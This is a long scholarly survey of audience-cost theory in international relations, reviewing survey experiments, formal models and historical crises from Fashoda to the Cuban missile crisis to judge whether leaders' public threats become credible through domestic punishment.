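Trager and Vavreck's respondents were happiest when the president made a threat that worked, so any dislike of threats was weaker than their liking for success. Kertzer and Brutger use political psychology to explain why some citizens react more to inconsistency and others to belligerence. A leader's audience cost would then depend partly on which citizens he relies on for support.

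### Excuses

Leaders who back down usually give a reason, so Trager and Vavreck tried adding one to their scenario. The president said that using force was not in US interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic leverage to secure a withdrawal. This explanation did not reduce his audience cost.

In Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), the president changed course after receiving new information, which gave him a better excuse. The audience cost disappeared. Levy and colleagues report that his approval was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant.

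Levy and colleagues used the same excuse and found a much larger effect. Their respondents read that new information suggested involvement was not in US interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval of the president who abandoned his threat rose from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than approval of a president who promised to stay out and did. In a smaller follow-up survey, they tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and the new information reduced it slightly more.

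Both excuses appealed to the national interest, but only the one in the later experiments worked. Trager and Vavreck's president offered only his own opinion, whereas in the later experiments something outside the president's control had changed. Respondents may have seen the first president as breaking his word and the second as responding sensibly to events. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found that Americans punished both Donald Trump and Barack Obama for empty threats, but less so if the president justified backing down.

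Good excuses for backing down are a serious problem for the theory. A leader who expects to find new information to justify it risks little or nothing by bluffing, and by Levy and colleagues' figures he might even gain from making a threat and withdrawing it. An adversary who understood this would have no reason to treat the leader's public threat as a commitment.

A leader would find the excuse harder to use in a real crisis. The survey presented the new information as fact, and no opposition politician or newspaper questioned whether it existed. Trager and Vavreck did vary whether the opposition party in Congress supported or sharply criticised the president, and this had no measurable effect on how his choice of words affected the audience cost. But in their story everyone agreed on what had happened. If Slantchev is right that citizens depend on the opposition and the media to tell them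 whether a policy was justified, much of the penalty would depend on how the dispute over the excuse turned out.

### Competence, reputation and the value of punishment

How well an excuse works may depend on why citizens object to a retreat. Citizens who mainly want a competent leader can forgive one who changes his mind for a good reason. A good reason helps less with citizens who mainly worry that other countries will stop believing their government, because foreigners may not accept it.

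The experiments disagree about whether citizens care more about the leader's competence or the country's reputation. Levendusky and Horowitz found that perceptions of competence were important in the decision to punish a leader. Nomikos and Sambanis reached a similar conclusion, and *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), written by one of them, argues that earlier research overestimated audience costs because it overlooked the role of competence. Levy and colleagues asked separately about the president's competence, the country's general reputation, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Concern about whether the country would be believed best explained the disapproval in their data, while the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Some of the disagreement may come from the word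 "reputation", which Levy and colleagues point out ordinary people may not understand as scholars do.

Citizens may not benefit from punishing their leader, whatever their reasons for doing so. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, examine Fearon's suggestion of a contract between citizens and their leader by working out which punishments would leave citizens best off.

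In their model, two countries share a territory worth 1, of which the home country holds y. The home leader privately learns his chance of winning a war. He can leave things as they are or start a crisis. If he starts one, the foreign government offers him a new share, x, and he either accepts it or fights. Suppose that if he starts a crisis and then settles, citizens reduce his chance of staying in office by k, compared with leaving things as they are. He values office as much as the whole territory.

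If some leaders stay out and others start a crisis and settle, the weakest leader who starts one must be indifferent between the two. This means that x = y + k, where x is the foreign government's offer, y is what the home country already holds, and k is the punishment for settling. The foreign government can't see how strong the leader is, but it can work out m, the lowest chance of winning at which a leader would start a crisis. Its best offer is x = m + c_F, where c_F is its own cost of war. Suppose the home country holds 0.4 of the territory and c_F is 0.2. Without any punishment, leaders start a crisis if their chance of winning is at least 20%, and the foreign government offers them 0.4, which is no more than they already had. If citizens reduce a settling leader's chance of staying in office by 10 percentage points, only leaders with at least a 30% chance of winning start a crisis,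 and the offer rises to 0.5. The foreign government offers more because the punishment deters weaker leaders, so those who still start a crisis are stronger on average.

Ashworth and Ramsay find that citizens always do best by punishing a leader who starts a crisis and backs down, relative to one who stays out. Tomz measured this penalty. Fearon's lock-in depends instead on how citizens treat a leader who backs down compared with one who fights, and the best policy there varies with the status quo and the costs of war. Sometimes citizens should reward a leader for fighting, because the reward strengthens his bargaining position. At other times they should punish him for fighting, because he bears less of the cost of war than they do and is too willing to start one. Trager and Vavreck's respondents preferred a president who fought to one who backed down, but citizens acting in their own interests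 would not always do so.

The model assumes that citizens will carry out the punishment they have chosen, and the surveys are some evidence for this. Tomz's respondents gave their opinions after the smaller country had fallen, and more of them still disapproved of a president who had made an empty threat than of one who had made no threat.

### Citizens of other countries

Most of these experiments used American respondents. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated several well-known experiments abroad, including one on audience costs. It reports a clear penalty for empty threats among 2,004 Brazilians. The estimated effect was −0.87, about eleven times its standard error.

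Chinese citizens cannot vote their national leaders out, but their leaders may still fear public anger over territorial disputes. To study how the government might calm that anger, Quek and Johnston ran a survey experiment in China in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2018). Their results suggest that leaders could reduce the pressure to fight by threatening Japan with economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation, or emphasising the economic cost of war.

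Quek and Johnston cite evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis, contrary to Fearon's view of what leaders want. A government with several ways of making a retreat acceptable at home can end a dispute more easily, but its public threats are less of a commitment if foreign governments know it has these options.

Quek and Johnston also found that American military threats might make the Chinese public more hostile and keep the crisis from easing. Like Britain's troop movements in 1755, a public threat from Washington could make it harder for both sides to back down, which would make the threat more believable but less likely to work.

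### From disapproval to credibility

A leader who loses approval in a survey experiment would not necessarily lose office. Trager and Vavreck argue that approval is a reasonable guide to a leader's incentives because it is closely related to his chances of re-election. But respondents judge the imaginary president immediately after reading about a single crisis, whereas voters may wait years for an election and then care more about something else.

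Trager and Vavreck cite a study of leaders' time in office that fits poorly with their assumption. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in power longer after winning a concession than after fighting or staying out of a crisis. They could not even expect to stay longer after winning a war than after losing one. If a lost war has no clear effect on a leader's survival, one might expect an abandoned threat to have even less. The selection problem makes this hard to judge, because leaders may enter only wars they expect to win or could survive losing. It is also possible that international crises have little effect on elections.

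Defenders of the theory can reply that a leader only has to fear that voters will remove him, whether or not they actually would. Tomz and three Stanford students, Caroline Andersen, Lauren Falcao and Merrit Kennedy, tested whether politicians expect voters to react badly to empty threats. In the summer of 2006 they invited all 646 members of the British House of Commons to face-to-face interviews, and 75 agreed. The group closely matched the House in party and experience, but had a higher share of men and of members interested in foreign affairs.

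In this experiment, 47 of the members read nearly the same invasion story, with a British prime minister in place of the president, and said whether most British voters would approve of how he had handled it. Tomz reports that 59% of those who read about an empty threat expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The difference of 44 points is uncertain because the sample was so small, with a 95% interval from 19 to 66, but even 19 points would be substantial.

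These answers are good evidence that politicians expect voters to dislike an empty threat, but weaker evidence that a prime minister would carry out a threat to avoid that disapproval. Tomz did not ask the members how much the disapproval would matter or what else a prime minister would consider. Four in ten of those who read about the empty threat did not predict that most voters would disapprove, and a leader who thought like them might expect to back down safely.

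If a threat is credible because the leader fears punishment by voters, that fear could be mistaken. Leaders who avoid empty threats never find out how voters would have reacted, so they have little chance to correct an exaggerated fear. This would not weaken the commitment as long as the adversary knew about the fear. But an adversary can learn what voters think from an opinion poll more easily than it can learn what a leader expects.

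Surveys of a leader's own citizens cannot show that an adversary notices the audience cost. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) instead made the United States the target of the threat. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,404 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Respondents read about a dispute in 2035 over an American military base in Country B, which borders its rival, Country A. In some versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw. Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship.

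The experiment had two stages because asking whether a threat was credible would have made little sense after revealing that it had not been carried out. Respondents first estimated how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. They then learned that it had not attacked, and said whether they thought its citizens approved of their leader's handling of the dispute.

The share of respondents who thought that Country A's citizens would approve was 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The share who had thought an attack likely was 21.8 points higher after a threat by a democracy and 23.7 points higher after a threat by a dictatorship. Country A's form of government made no significant difference to either result. When the British members of parliament were asked which leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32%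 chose the dictator, and 22% saw no difference. Some thought a dictator had more to fear because he depends on looking strong and may be killed if he loses power.

Takei and colleagues found that people in a threatened country can recognise another leader's audience costs and that they believe his threats more than his silence. This does not show that they believe the threats because of the audience costs. A public threat may also convince people because its maker has an international reputation to lose, as the researchers acknowledge about earlier studies. The respondents were members of the public rather than officials, and the survey asked them directly what Country A's citizens would think, whereas a government that receives an ultimatum has to think of that question for itself.

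## Historians' objections from real crises

Survey respondents disapprove of a hypothetical leader who backs down from a threat, but in a real crisis citizens have many other things to judge him on, and his adversary may not be thinking about them at all. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found very few. The historian Marc Trachtenberg was also sceptical in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which begins with a crisis of 1875. Political scientists debated the question in *Do audience costs exist?* (2012), a symposium in *Security Studies*. It opened with *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* by Kenneth Schultz, who had earlier suggested testing the theory by tracing how leaders made decisions in past crises.

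The critics argue that leaders avoid public threats that would commit them, and that adversaries do not conclude from such threats that a leader cannot back down. They also object that the messages that settled crises often went through private channels.

### How the studies chose their crises

Snyder and Borghard chose their cases mainly from a catalogue of international crises by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld. They looked for democracies that had threatened authoritarian states since 1945, a period for which opinion polls often exist. From these they picked the crises that audience-cost theory should explain most easily, either because a leader had issued a clear ultimatum or because domestic politics seemed to fit the theory, as when officials privately worried that voters would punish a retreat. Their four main cases were the Suez crisis of 1956, the Iran hostage crisis, the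 1962 war between China and India, and the Cuban missile crisis.

The best evidence for the theory would have been a public that opposed military action before a threat and then punished its leader for not carrying the threat out, because only the leader's inconsistency could explain that reaction. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of it. This is a demanding test, because citizens who never wanted to fight have a good reason to forgive a leader who doesn't. The lack of clear cases suggests that citizens care more about policy than about consistency, but they might still care somewhat about both.

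Since no crisis met this test, they asked four questions about each one. Was the threat clear enough to commit the leader? Did his critics object to the broken threat or to the policy? Would citizens have worried about the country's reputation even without a threat? And did the adversary consider what would happen to the leader at home?

Trachtenberg chose great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. *Audience costs*, a set of university course notes, lists them, including the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, Fashoda in 1898, the Moroccan crises of 1905–06 and 1911, the Czech crisis of 1938, the Iranian crisis of 1946 and the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958–62. Trachtenberg argued that for the theory to hold, the adversary had to understand that the democratic leader would find it hard to give way. Slantchev thinks some of these crises cannot test the theory because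 there was no threat of war for audience costs to support. France could not hope to deter Germany by force in 1905, and neither side wanted to risk war over Berlin in 1948. Trachtenberg's selection also leaves out crises that ended in war, although Fearon's model implies that some public commitments will lead to war.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue more generally, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, against searching the most promising cases. Such a search can show that audience costs are no more common there than elsewhere, but it cannot show that leaders are unable to use them. This is a fair defence of the claim that leaders can sometimes tie their hands in public, but a weaker defence of Fearon's original claim that domestic audiences are crucial to understanding why crises occur and how they unfold. If domestic audiences are that important, there should be clear evidence of their influence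 in at least some of the cases where they were most likely to matter.

### Leaders who avoid committing themselves

A threat can create an audience cost only if citizens can tell when the leader has not carried it out, and leaders seldom make threats that clear. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a particular military action. The few clear ultimatums almost always came from governments already resolved to fight, some of which were looking to justify an attack.

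Leaders have good reasons to be vague. They want to pressure an opponent while finding out how far he will go, and a leader who commits himself too early may end up in a war he would otherwise have avoided. A vague threat also lets a leader excuse backing down by saying that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or that he had meant a boycott. Fearon admitted in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, which his signalling model does not predict.

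President Eisenhower adjusted his threats in this way in 1954 and 1955, when Communist China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. At first he hedged in public to win over Americans who opposed a war. Later he said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". After protests at home and abroad, he sent an admiral to propose that Chiang withdraw his troops from the islands. China eventually backed down, even though the protests had shown how divided Americans were.

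Some presidents prefer to keep a crisis out of public view. Matthew Baum's *Going Private* (2004) is about how public opinion and audience costs affect what American presidents say in foreign policy crises. An audience cost helps a president if his threat succeeds and hurts him if it fails, so a president who is unsure of success has a reason to say little. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) describe a related trade-off, in which the better a leader can control how citizens see a crisis, the less he can make credible commitments to other governments.

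In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, the published version of his reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev (2012) answers that such caution makes sense only if backing down is costly. Trachtenberg's argument therefore assumes the cost that other theorists have found hardest to explain. Slantchev adds that leaders cannot always act in secret or control public opinion. In 1878, even Russia's autocratic government gave in to nationalist feeling and refused concessions until it was isolated and close to war with Britain.

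This reply is a better argument that audience costs exist than that they help make threats credible. Slantchev accepts that if leaders usually avoid these costs, the costs will seldom make a threat credible. Leaders may also avoid public threats for reasons unrelated to their own voters. A public threat may provoke the opponent into attacking, make it harder for him to concede, or draw other countries into the dispute. Trachtenberg gives evidence of all these fears, so a leader's caution does not by itself show that he expected punishment at home.

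It is also hard to prove that a leader was not trying to tie his hands. Gartzke and Lupu point out that he would be unwise to write down such a plan, since citizens who learned that he was manipulating them might refuse to punish him for backing down. He might also understand how his words affect his political future without ever saying so. Historians can therefore learn more from the record about how citizens and opponents reacted to a speech than about why a leader made it.

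### Suez and Tehran

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt to give themselves a pretext for seizing the canal. On 30 October they issued an unusually clear ultimatum that gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but they accepted a ceasefire on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

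The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, suffered little for this retreat. In September, 49% of British respondents opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34% supported it. In early November, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% approved. Shortly after the ceasefire, however, 53% agreed with the way Eden had handled the crisis. In December, 53% said it had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34% would have preferred to continue the operation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, although some hawks in his party may have gently pushed him. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election.

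Snyder and Borghard found that Eden's critics cared about the policy itself. The Labour opposition objected to the use of force, and the Conservatives who complained about the withdrawal had wanted a hard line from the beginning. Polls cannot show how popular Eden would have been if he had never made the threat. But most people still approved of him just after he abandoned a very public ultimatum, so any penalty for inconsistency was too small to deprive him of majority approval.

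The Iran hostage crisis did hurt President Carter politically. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Carter's approval rating rose from 32% to 61% in the first weeks. At that point 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action. On 17 April 1980 he warned that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he launched a rescue mission, which he had to abort, and he never took the military action he had threatened.

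Americans had become more hawkish before Carter made this threat, and their impatience helped push him into making it. After the failed rescue, 70% said he had been right to try and should try again, while 62% disapproved of his handling of the hostage situation. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had broken his word to Iran, though no poll had asked about this and some people may have minded. But Carter would probably have lost support for failing to free the hostages even if he had never threatened Iran.

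### Whether adversaries noticed

Snyder and Borghard doubt that governments usually ask whether an opponent's citizens would punish their leader for retreating. Psychologists have found that people tend to see opponents as more united than they are, and to explain their actions by their character instead of the pressures on them. In 1956 Nasser did pay attention to British opinion, but it reassured him. After watching film of a huge anti-war rally in London's Trafalgar Square, he cancelled plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Schultz argues that Labour's opposition made Eden's threat less credible, so his accountability to the public weakened his position.

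Slantchev finds this objection hard to reconcile with the claim that leaders avoid public commitments. He asks why opponents would ignore commitments that tie a leader's hands, and why leaders would avoid making them if opponents are right that they bind nobody. His argument assumes that opponents see what leaders see. But a prime minister usually understands his own party and voters much better than a foreign government does, so a commitment could bind him without impressing his adversary. That would be dangerous, because the adversary would underestimate the audience cost and might resist a leader who can no longer retreat.

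Slantchev is more persuasive when he criticizes the evidence. During the Eastern Crisis, Britain threatened Russia with war over the peace terms Russia had imposed on the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg writes that the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, only wanted to make it clear that Britain would fight and was not trying to limit his own freedom. Slantchev replies that making this clear was the difficulty, because Russia had to learn how much it would have to concede, and that depended on how committed Britain was.

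Trachtenberg's evidence that British speeches did not matter comes from the Russian ambassador, who advised his government not to be provoked by them. As Slantchev says, the ambassador could have given this advice while believing that public opinion made it hard for Britain to compromise. The advice is also not evidence of what the Russian government thought. After Russia gave way at the Congress of Berlin, its leaders blamed the ambassador for the humiliation, and his career was over.

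### Fashoda, 1898

In July 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in a region Britain wanted to keep for itself. A larger British force arrived in September and confronted it. The two governments had exchanged messages privately, but in October the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published some of the correspondence, which showed his government had taken a hard line. France agreed to leave in early November.

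British observers thought that publication had committed their government. Trachtenberg also says that it prompted many speeches, after which Salisbury could not make even minor concessions. But he doubts that Salisbury wanted this result. Salisbury described English opinion as "extremely overexcited" and hoped that people would calm down once they knew the facts. Snyder and Borghard add that the public was "incensed" as soon as it learned what France had done, and that hardliners in Salisbury's cabinet were already pressing him to stand firm. A concession would therefore have hurt him politically even if he had published nothing. Publishing the papers may have increased the damage, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

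Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that Britain's military preparations made the French give way, and that its speeches and published letters did not. They disagree about why France had sent the expedition. Trachtenberg considers French policy irrational because Britain had made its position so clear. Slantchev thinks it was a reasonable gamble, because the legality of Britain's occupation of Egypt was in dispute and, with Russian support, France might have obtained an international conference and some concessions elsewhere in Africa. French deputies had voted by 477 to 18 to fund the mission. If Slantchev is right, the French did not know how far Britain would go until they saw its forces prepare. That supports the general idea of costly signals but gives audience costs little part in the outcome.

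### Morocco, 1911

In July 1911, as France was extending its control over Morocco, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, wanted French territory in central Africa in return for accepting French control. He negotiated this compensation privately with the French ambassador, but he also encouraged nationalist feeling at home. Trachtenberg accepts that he did this, at least in a limited way, to strengthen Germany's bargaining position. This is one of the clearest examples of a leader trying to use his public as Fearon describes, and the government he served was not a democracy.

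In November Germany accepted part of the French Congo, much less than Kiderlen had asked for. Many Germans saw the settlement as a humiliation, and Trachtenberg writes that their government paid "a huge political price". Slantchev reasonably takes this as evidence that audience costs exist. But Germany still backed down, so Kiderlen had created an audience cost without reaching lock-in.

Britain made its own public threat on 21 July, when David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned in a speech at the Mansion House in London that Britain would not let other powers ignore it where its vital interests were at stake. Trachtenberg thinks the speech had a major effect on the outcome. In his view, British leaders only wanted Germany to know that they would fight if it asked for too much, and were not trying to make retreat impossible.

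A leader who sends that message in public can create an audience cost without intending to. The test of the theory is whether the Germans took the speech more seriously because Lloyd George made it in front of British voters. Slantchev complains that Trachtenberg offers no evidence about its effect on German calculations. Without that evidence, the crisis can't be counted as a success for the theory either, since Germany may have yielded because of Britain's navy, its support for France, or the risk of a European war.

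### India and China, 1959–1962

India discovered in 1958 that China was building a road through disputed territory in the western Himalayas. It demanded a Chinese withdrawal in private letters, and the Indian public knew nothing of the dispute until September 1959, when Nehru's government released the first of the correspondence. Nehru told parliament that China was a bully and repeatedly mentioned the possibility of war, though he also admitted that parts of the border were unclear. His government released more papers over the next three years. India moved troops forward into the disputed area. On 20 October 1962 China attacked and drove them out, then chose to withdraw a month later.

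Several historians believe that publication trapped Nehru. Richard Ned Lebow writes that Nehru became a prisoner of nationalist passions he had helped to arouse. When Nehru considered exchanging territory with China, he reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to it. Slantchev shares this view and thinks the two governments might have settled the dispute peacefully if it had stayed private.

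Snyder and Borghard accept that this is the strongest case for the theory, but they doubt that the letters changed what Nehru would have done. He dominated Indian politics and held hawkish views of his own throughout. According to the historian Neville Maxwell, public interest in the border had died down by the end of 1960, when Nehru chose to move troops forward. Maxwell argues that publication locked Nehru into positions he had already taken. Nehru also told Indians that their army was strong enough to deal with China, so they saw no reason to concede anything to a country they considered an aggressor.

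Both accounts can be partly right. Publication could have made it harder for Nehru to reconsider in 1961 or 1962, even if he had no wish to compromise in 1959. But citizens were angry about losing territory, and many would have opposed a concession even if Nehru had never made a threat. Slantchev counts such anger as an audience cost if the leader's own statements helped produce it, while Snyder and Borghard count only punishment for failing to carry out the threat. This difference explains much of their disagreement about India.

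It is unclear how China's leaders interpreted Indian politics. Slantchev writes that they clearly believed Nehru had committed himself to conceding nothing, but Snyder and Borghard report less consistent evidence. According to research on a 1959 Chinese Politburo meeting about Tibet, Mao took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that the Indian government supported the Tibetan rebels, which would mean he did not see the press as an independent pressure on Nehru. A Chinese military historian, however, says Mao thought Nehru was being aggressive partly to distract Indians from problems at home. Thomas Christensen suggests that the Chinese may have expected India to attack but thought it had badly overestimated its own strength. Any of these beliefs could have led China to fight, but only the one Slantchev describes involves a public commitment that constrained Nehru.

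### Settlements made in private

Observers may credit a public threat for a concession that a government made for another reason. In early 1946 the Soviet Union refused to withdraw its troops from northern Iran, the United States protested publicly, and the troops left. Trachtenberg treats this as a success for American threats. Slantchev argues from Soviet documents that Moscow had been using the troops to obtain oil concessions. Iran negotiated an oil agreement in secret and misled the United Nations Security Council about the talks, and Moscow had already decided to withdraw when the public confrontation in the Council took place. The Iranian parliament later rejected the agreement, so the Soviet Union got no oil and appeared to have given way to American pressure.

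Private threats seem to have had some effect in Tehran as well. Early in the hostage crisis, the Carter administration warned Iran, partly through private messages, of "extremely grave" consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial. Carter also sent an aircraft carrier to the region. Gary Sick, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, believed that Iran's leaders found the warning credible and heeded it. Carter's later public threat did not secure the hostages' release. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the outcomes differed because of what Carter demanded. Iran could leave the hostages unharmed without conceding much, but releasing them would have meant giving up the whole dispute.

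Cases like these do not refute Fearon's claim that public threats can be credible, since his model leaves out private messages. Leaders who fear audience costs would also naturally settle privately, because secrecy makes concessions easier for both sides. Kurizaki used this advantage to explain why a leader might choose a private threat, and illustrated his theory with the Alaska boundary dispute. Other scholars think private threats are informative for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. Trager (2024), in *Long Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*, argues that a threatened state may change its alliances or side against the threatener in later wars.

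### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy gave his first public warning in the Cuban missile crisis before he knew there were nuclear missiles on the island. A Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, had been publicising rumours about them. On 4 September Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later claimed that the administration had issued the warning to satisfy domestic opinion, without seriously expecting the Soviet Union to place missiles there. About 70% of Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba, though not war.

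On 16 October, after photographs revealed the missiles, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care about them. He thought doing nothing would now increase the risks, because he had said he would not accept them. This is good evidence that a leader can regret a public threat because of the consequences of ignoring it. But Kennedy did not say whether he was worried about American voters or about what the Soviet Union would do next. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the problem was mainly one of domestic politics. He also saw a way out, since the administration had promised only to act and could choose how.

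Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and imposed a naval blockade. He was specific about stopping ships but did not say what he would do if the missiles stayed. The next day his brother Robert, the attorney general, told him that he would have faced impeachment if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed. Kennedy secretly taped these conversations, which are especially valuable because, as Gartzke and Lupu warn, leaders seldom record such calculations. Snyder and Borghard read the conversations as showing that he feared a hawkish public more than punishment for breaking his word, and that he was trying to keep his options open.

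Meanwhile the two governments were bargaining over American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal on 27 October. Kennedy was willing to agree, but only in private, because he did not want his allies to think that he would trade away their protection. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned him that the United States would remove the missile bases in Cuba if the Soviet Union did not. He asked for an answer by the next day. He also assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters could be gone within four or five months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The only American concession made public was a promise not to invade the island.

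Khrushchev showed little sign of thinking about audience costs. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him before Kennedy's September warning that putting missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion in the U.S.", but Khrushchev went ahead. He seems to have expected Kennedy to keep any discovery quiet until after the November elections. One of Khrushchev's aides later said it had not occurred to anyone in Moscow that a public demand about Turkey would make things harder for the White House.

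Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg dismisses Gromyko's concern about American politics while relying on a Russian ambassador's lack of concern in 1878. He is right that both men were advisers and that neither man's opinion proves what his government believed. But Kennedy had not yet made his threat when Gromyko gave his warning, so Gromyko was predicting that Americans would be angry about the missiles themselves. The warning shows that a senior Soviet official understood American opinion, but it is little evidence of whether he thought a public threat would make it harder for Kennedy to back down.

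Khrushchev had other reasons to retreat. By the last weekend of October he faced a naval blockade, American forces preparing to attack Cuba, and a growing danger of nuclear war. Dobrynin's report of the meeting reached Moscow on 28 October, when the Soviet leaders were already discussing how to end the crisis, so it is uncertain how much the private offer or warning influenced their decision. The warning was also not entirely independent of Kennedy's public statements. Americans did not know what his brother had told Dobrynin, but they knew that the president had demanded that the missiles be removed, and they would have noticed if the missiles had stayed.

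## Whether democracies' threats succeed more often

Statistical studies cover hundreds of crises, far more than the handful that historians can examine in detail. Most of these studies test the prediction that elected leaders' threats should succeed more often than dictators' threats, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) calls this the democratic credibility hypothesis.

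In Fearon's model, the state with the stronger domestic audience has the advantage, whatever kind of government it has. To predict that democracies' threats succeed more often, Fearon had to assume that democracies have stronger audiences. According to *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008), he assumed this because elected leaders cannot control whether voters punish them for retreating. But Fearon did not deny that some autocrats could create audience costs, and his list of historical audiences includes kings, rival ministers and politburos, the committees that run communist parties.

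Gartzke and Lupu point out that audience costs may matter even if Fearon was wrong about democracies. But other scholars have relied on the democratic advantage to explain why democracies win their wars, keep their alliances and seldom fight each other. Those explanations would lose some of their support if democracies had no such advantage.

### Who can punish an autocrat

Weeks argues that most autocrats depend on a small group of powerful supporters, who can punish them much as voters punish a president. For this to make an autocrat's threats credible, the supporters must be able and willing to act together against him, they must disapprove when he backs down, and foreign governments must be able to see that he is at risk. Weeks finds no clear reason why elites in an autocracy would mind a retreat less than voters do, so her predictions depend on the other two conditions.

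She compares coordination to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Two officials who want a new leader will succeed if both move against him. An official who moves alone may go to prison, so he will do nothing unless he trusts the other to act. They could coordinate by talking, but that is dangerous if the leader controls the secret police.

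The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured majorities in the party's leading bodies and the cooperation of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had little to lose from his fall. In Argentina, the military junta that ruled from 1976 to 1983 ousted three of its own leaders. By contrast, many of the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie's most trusted ministers owed their careers entirely to him and would have fallen with him.

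Foreigners could see some of these differences. *The Times* of London reported in November 1962 that Khrushchev faced criticism at home for removing the missiles from Cuba. It also reported that Kim Il Sung, the ruler of North Korea, had purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, which gave readers no reason to think anyone could punish him. New democracies can also fail the visibility condition, because foreigners do not yet know whether the leaders of these countries will obey the new rules.

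Weeks calls this condition undemanding. A foreign government needs to know only that somebody could punish the leader, not what those people think about the dispute. But it still has to consider the leader's position at home, and Khrushchev showed little sign of doing that even when the leader was an American president.

### Why observed punishments are misleading

Schultz (2001) explains in *Looking for Audience Costs* that comparing how often democratic and autocratic leaders lose office after backing down would be a misleading test of the hypothesis. Because of the selection problem, the comparison would leave out most of the leaders who face the heaviest punishment.

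Suppose six leaders have a chance to bluff, and any bluff would fail. In the first case, they face the audience costs in the table, measured in points of public or elite support, and bluff only if they would lose fewer than 5 points. In the second case, there are no audience costs, but leaders A, B and D still don't bluff because they think bluffing is dangerous policy.

| Leader | Audience cost, case 1 | Audience cost, case 2 | Bluffs? | Visible loss, case 1 | Visible loss, case 2 |
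|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (elected) | 35 | 0 | No | None | None |
| B (elected) | 30 | 0 | No | None | None |
| C (elected) | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| D (unelected) | 15 | 0 | No | None | None |
| E (unelected) | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| F (unelected) | 2 | 0 | Yes | 2 | 0 |

In the first case, the average audience cost is 15 points of support, but the leaders who bluff lose only about 3. Elected leaders face an average cost of 23 points and unelected leaders 7, yet their visible losses differ by only one point. In either case, a historian would find three failed bluffs and could easily overlook the losses that followed, because support moves by a few points for many reasons.

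Schultz used a formal model and computer simulations to show that observed punishments understate both the average audience cost and the difference between types of government. This explains why there would be little evidence of punishment if audience costs were large, but the lack of evidence does not show that they are large. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because empty threats are bad policy. Leaders A, B and D avoid them for this reason in the second case.

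### Whether targets resist

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by studying how the target responds instead. If democracies have larger audience costs, their threats should be more credible and their targets should resist less often. Several studies have tested such predictions with the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which records threats and uses of force between states since 1816.

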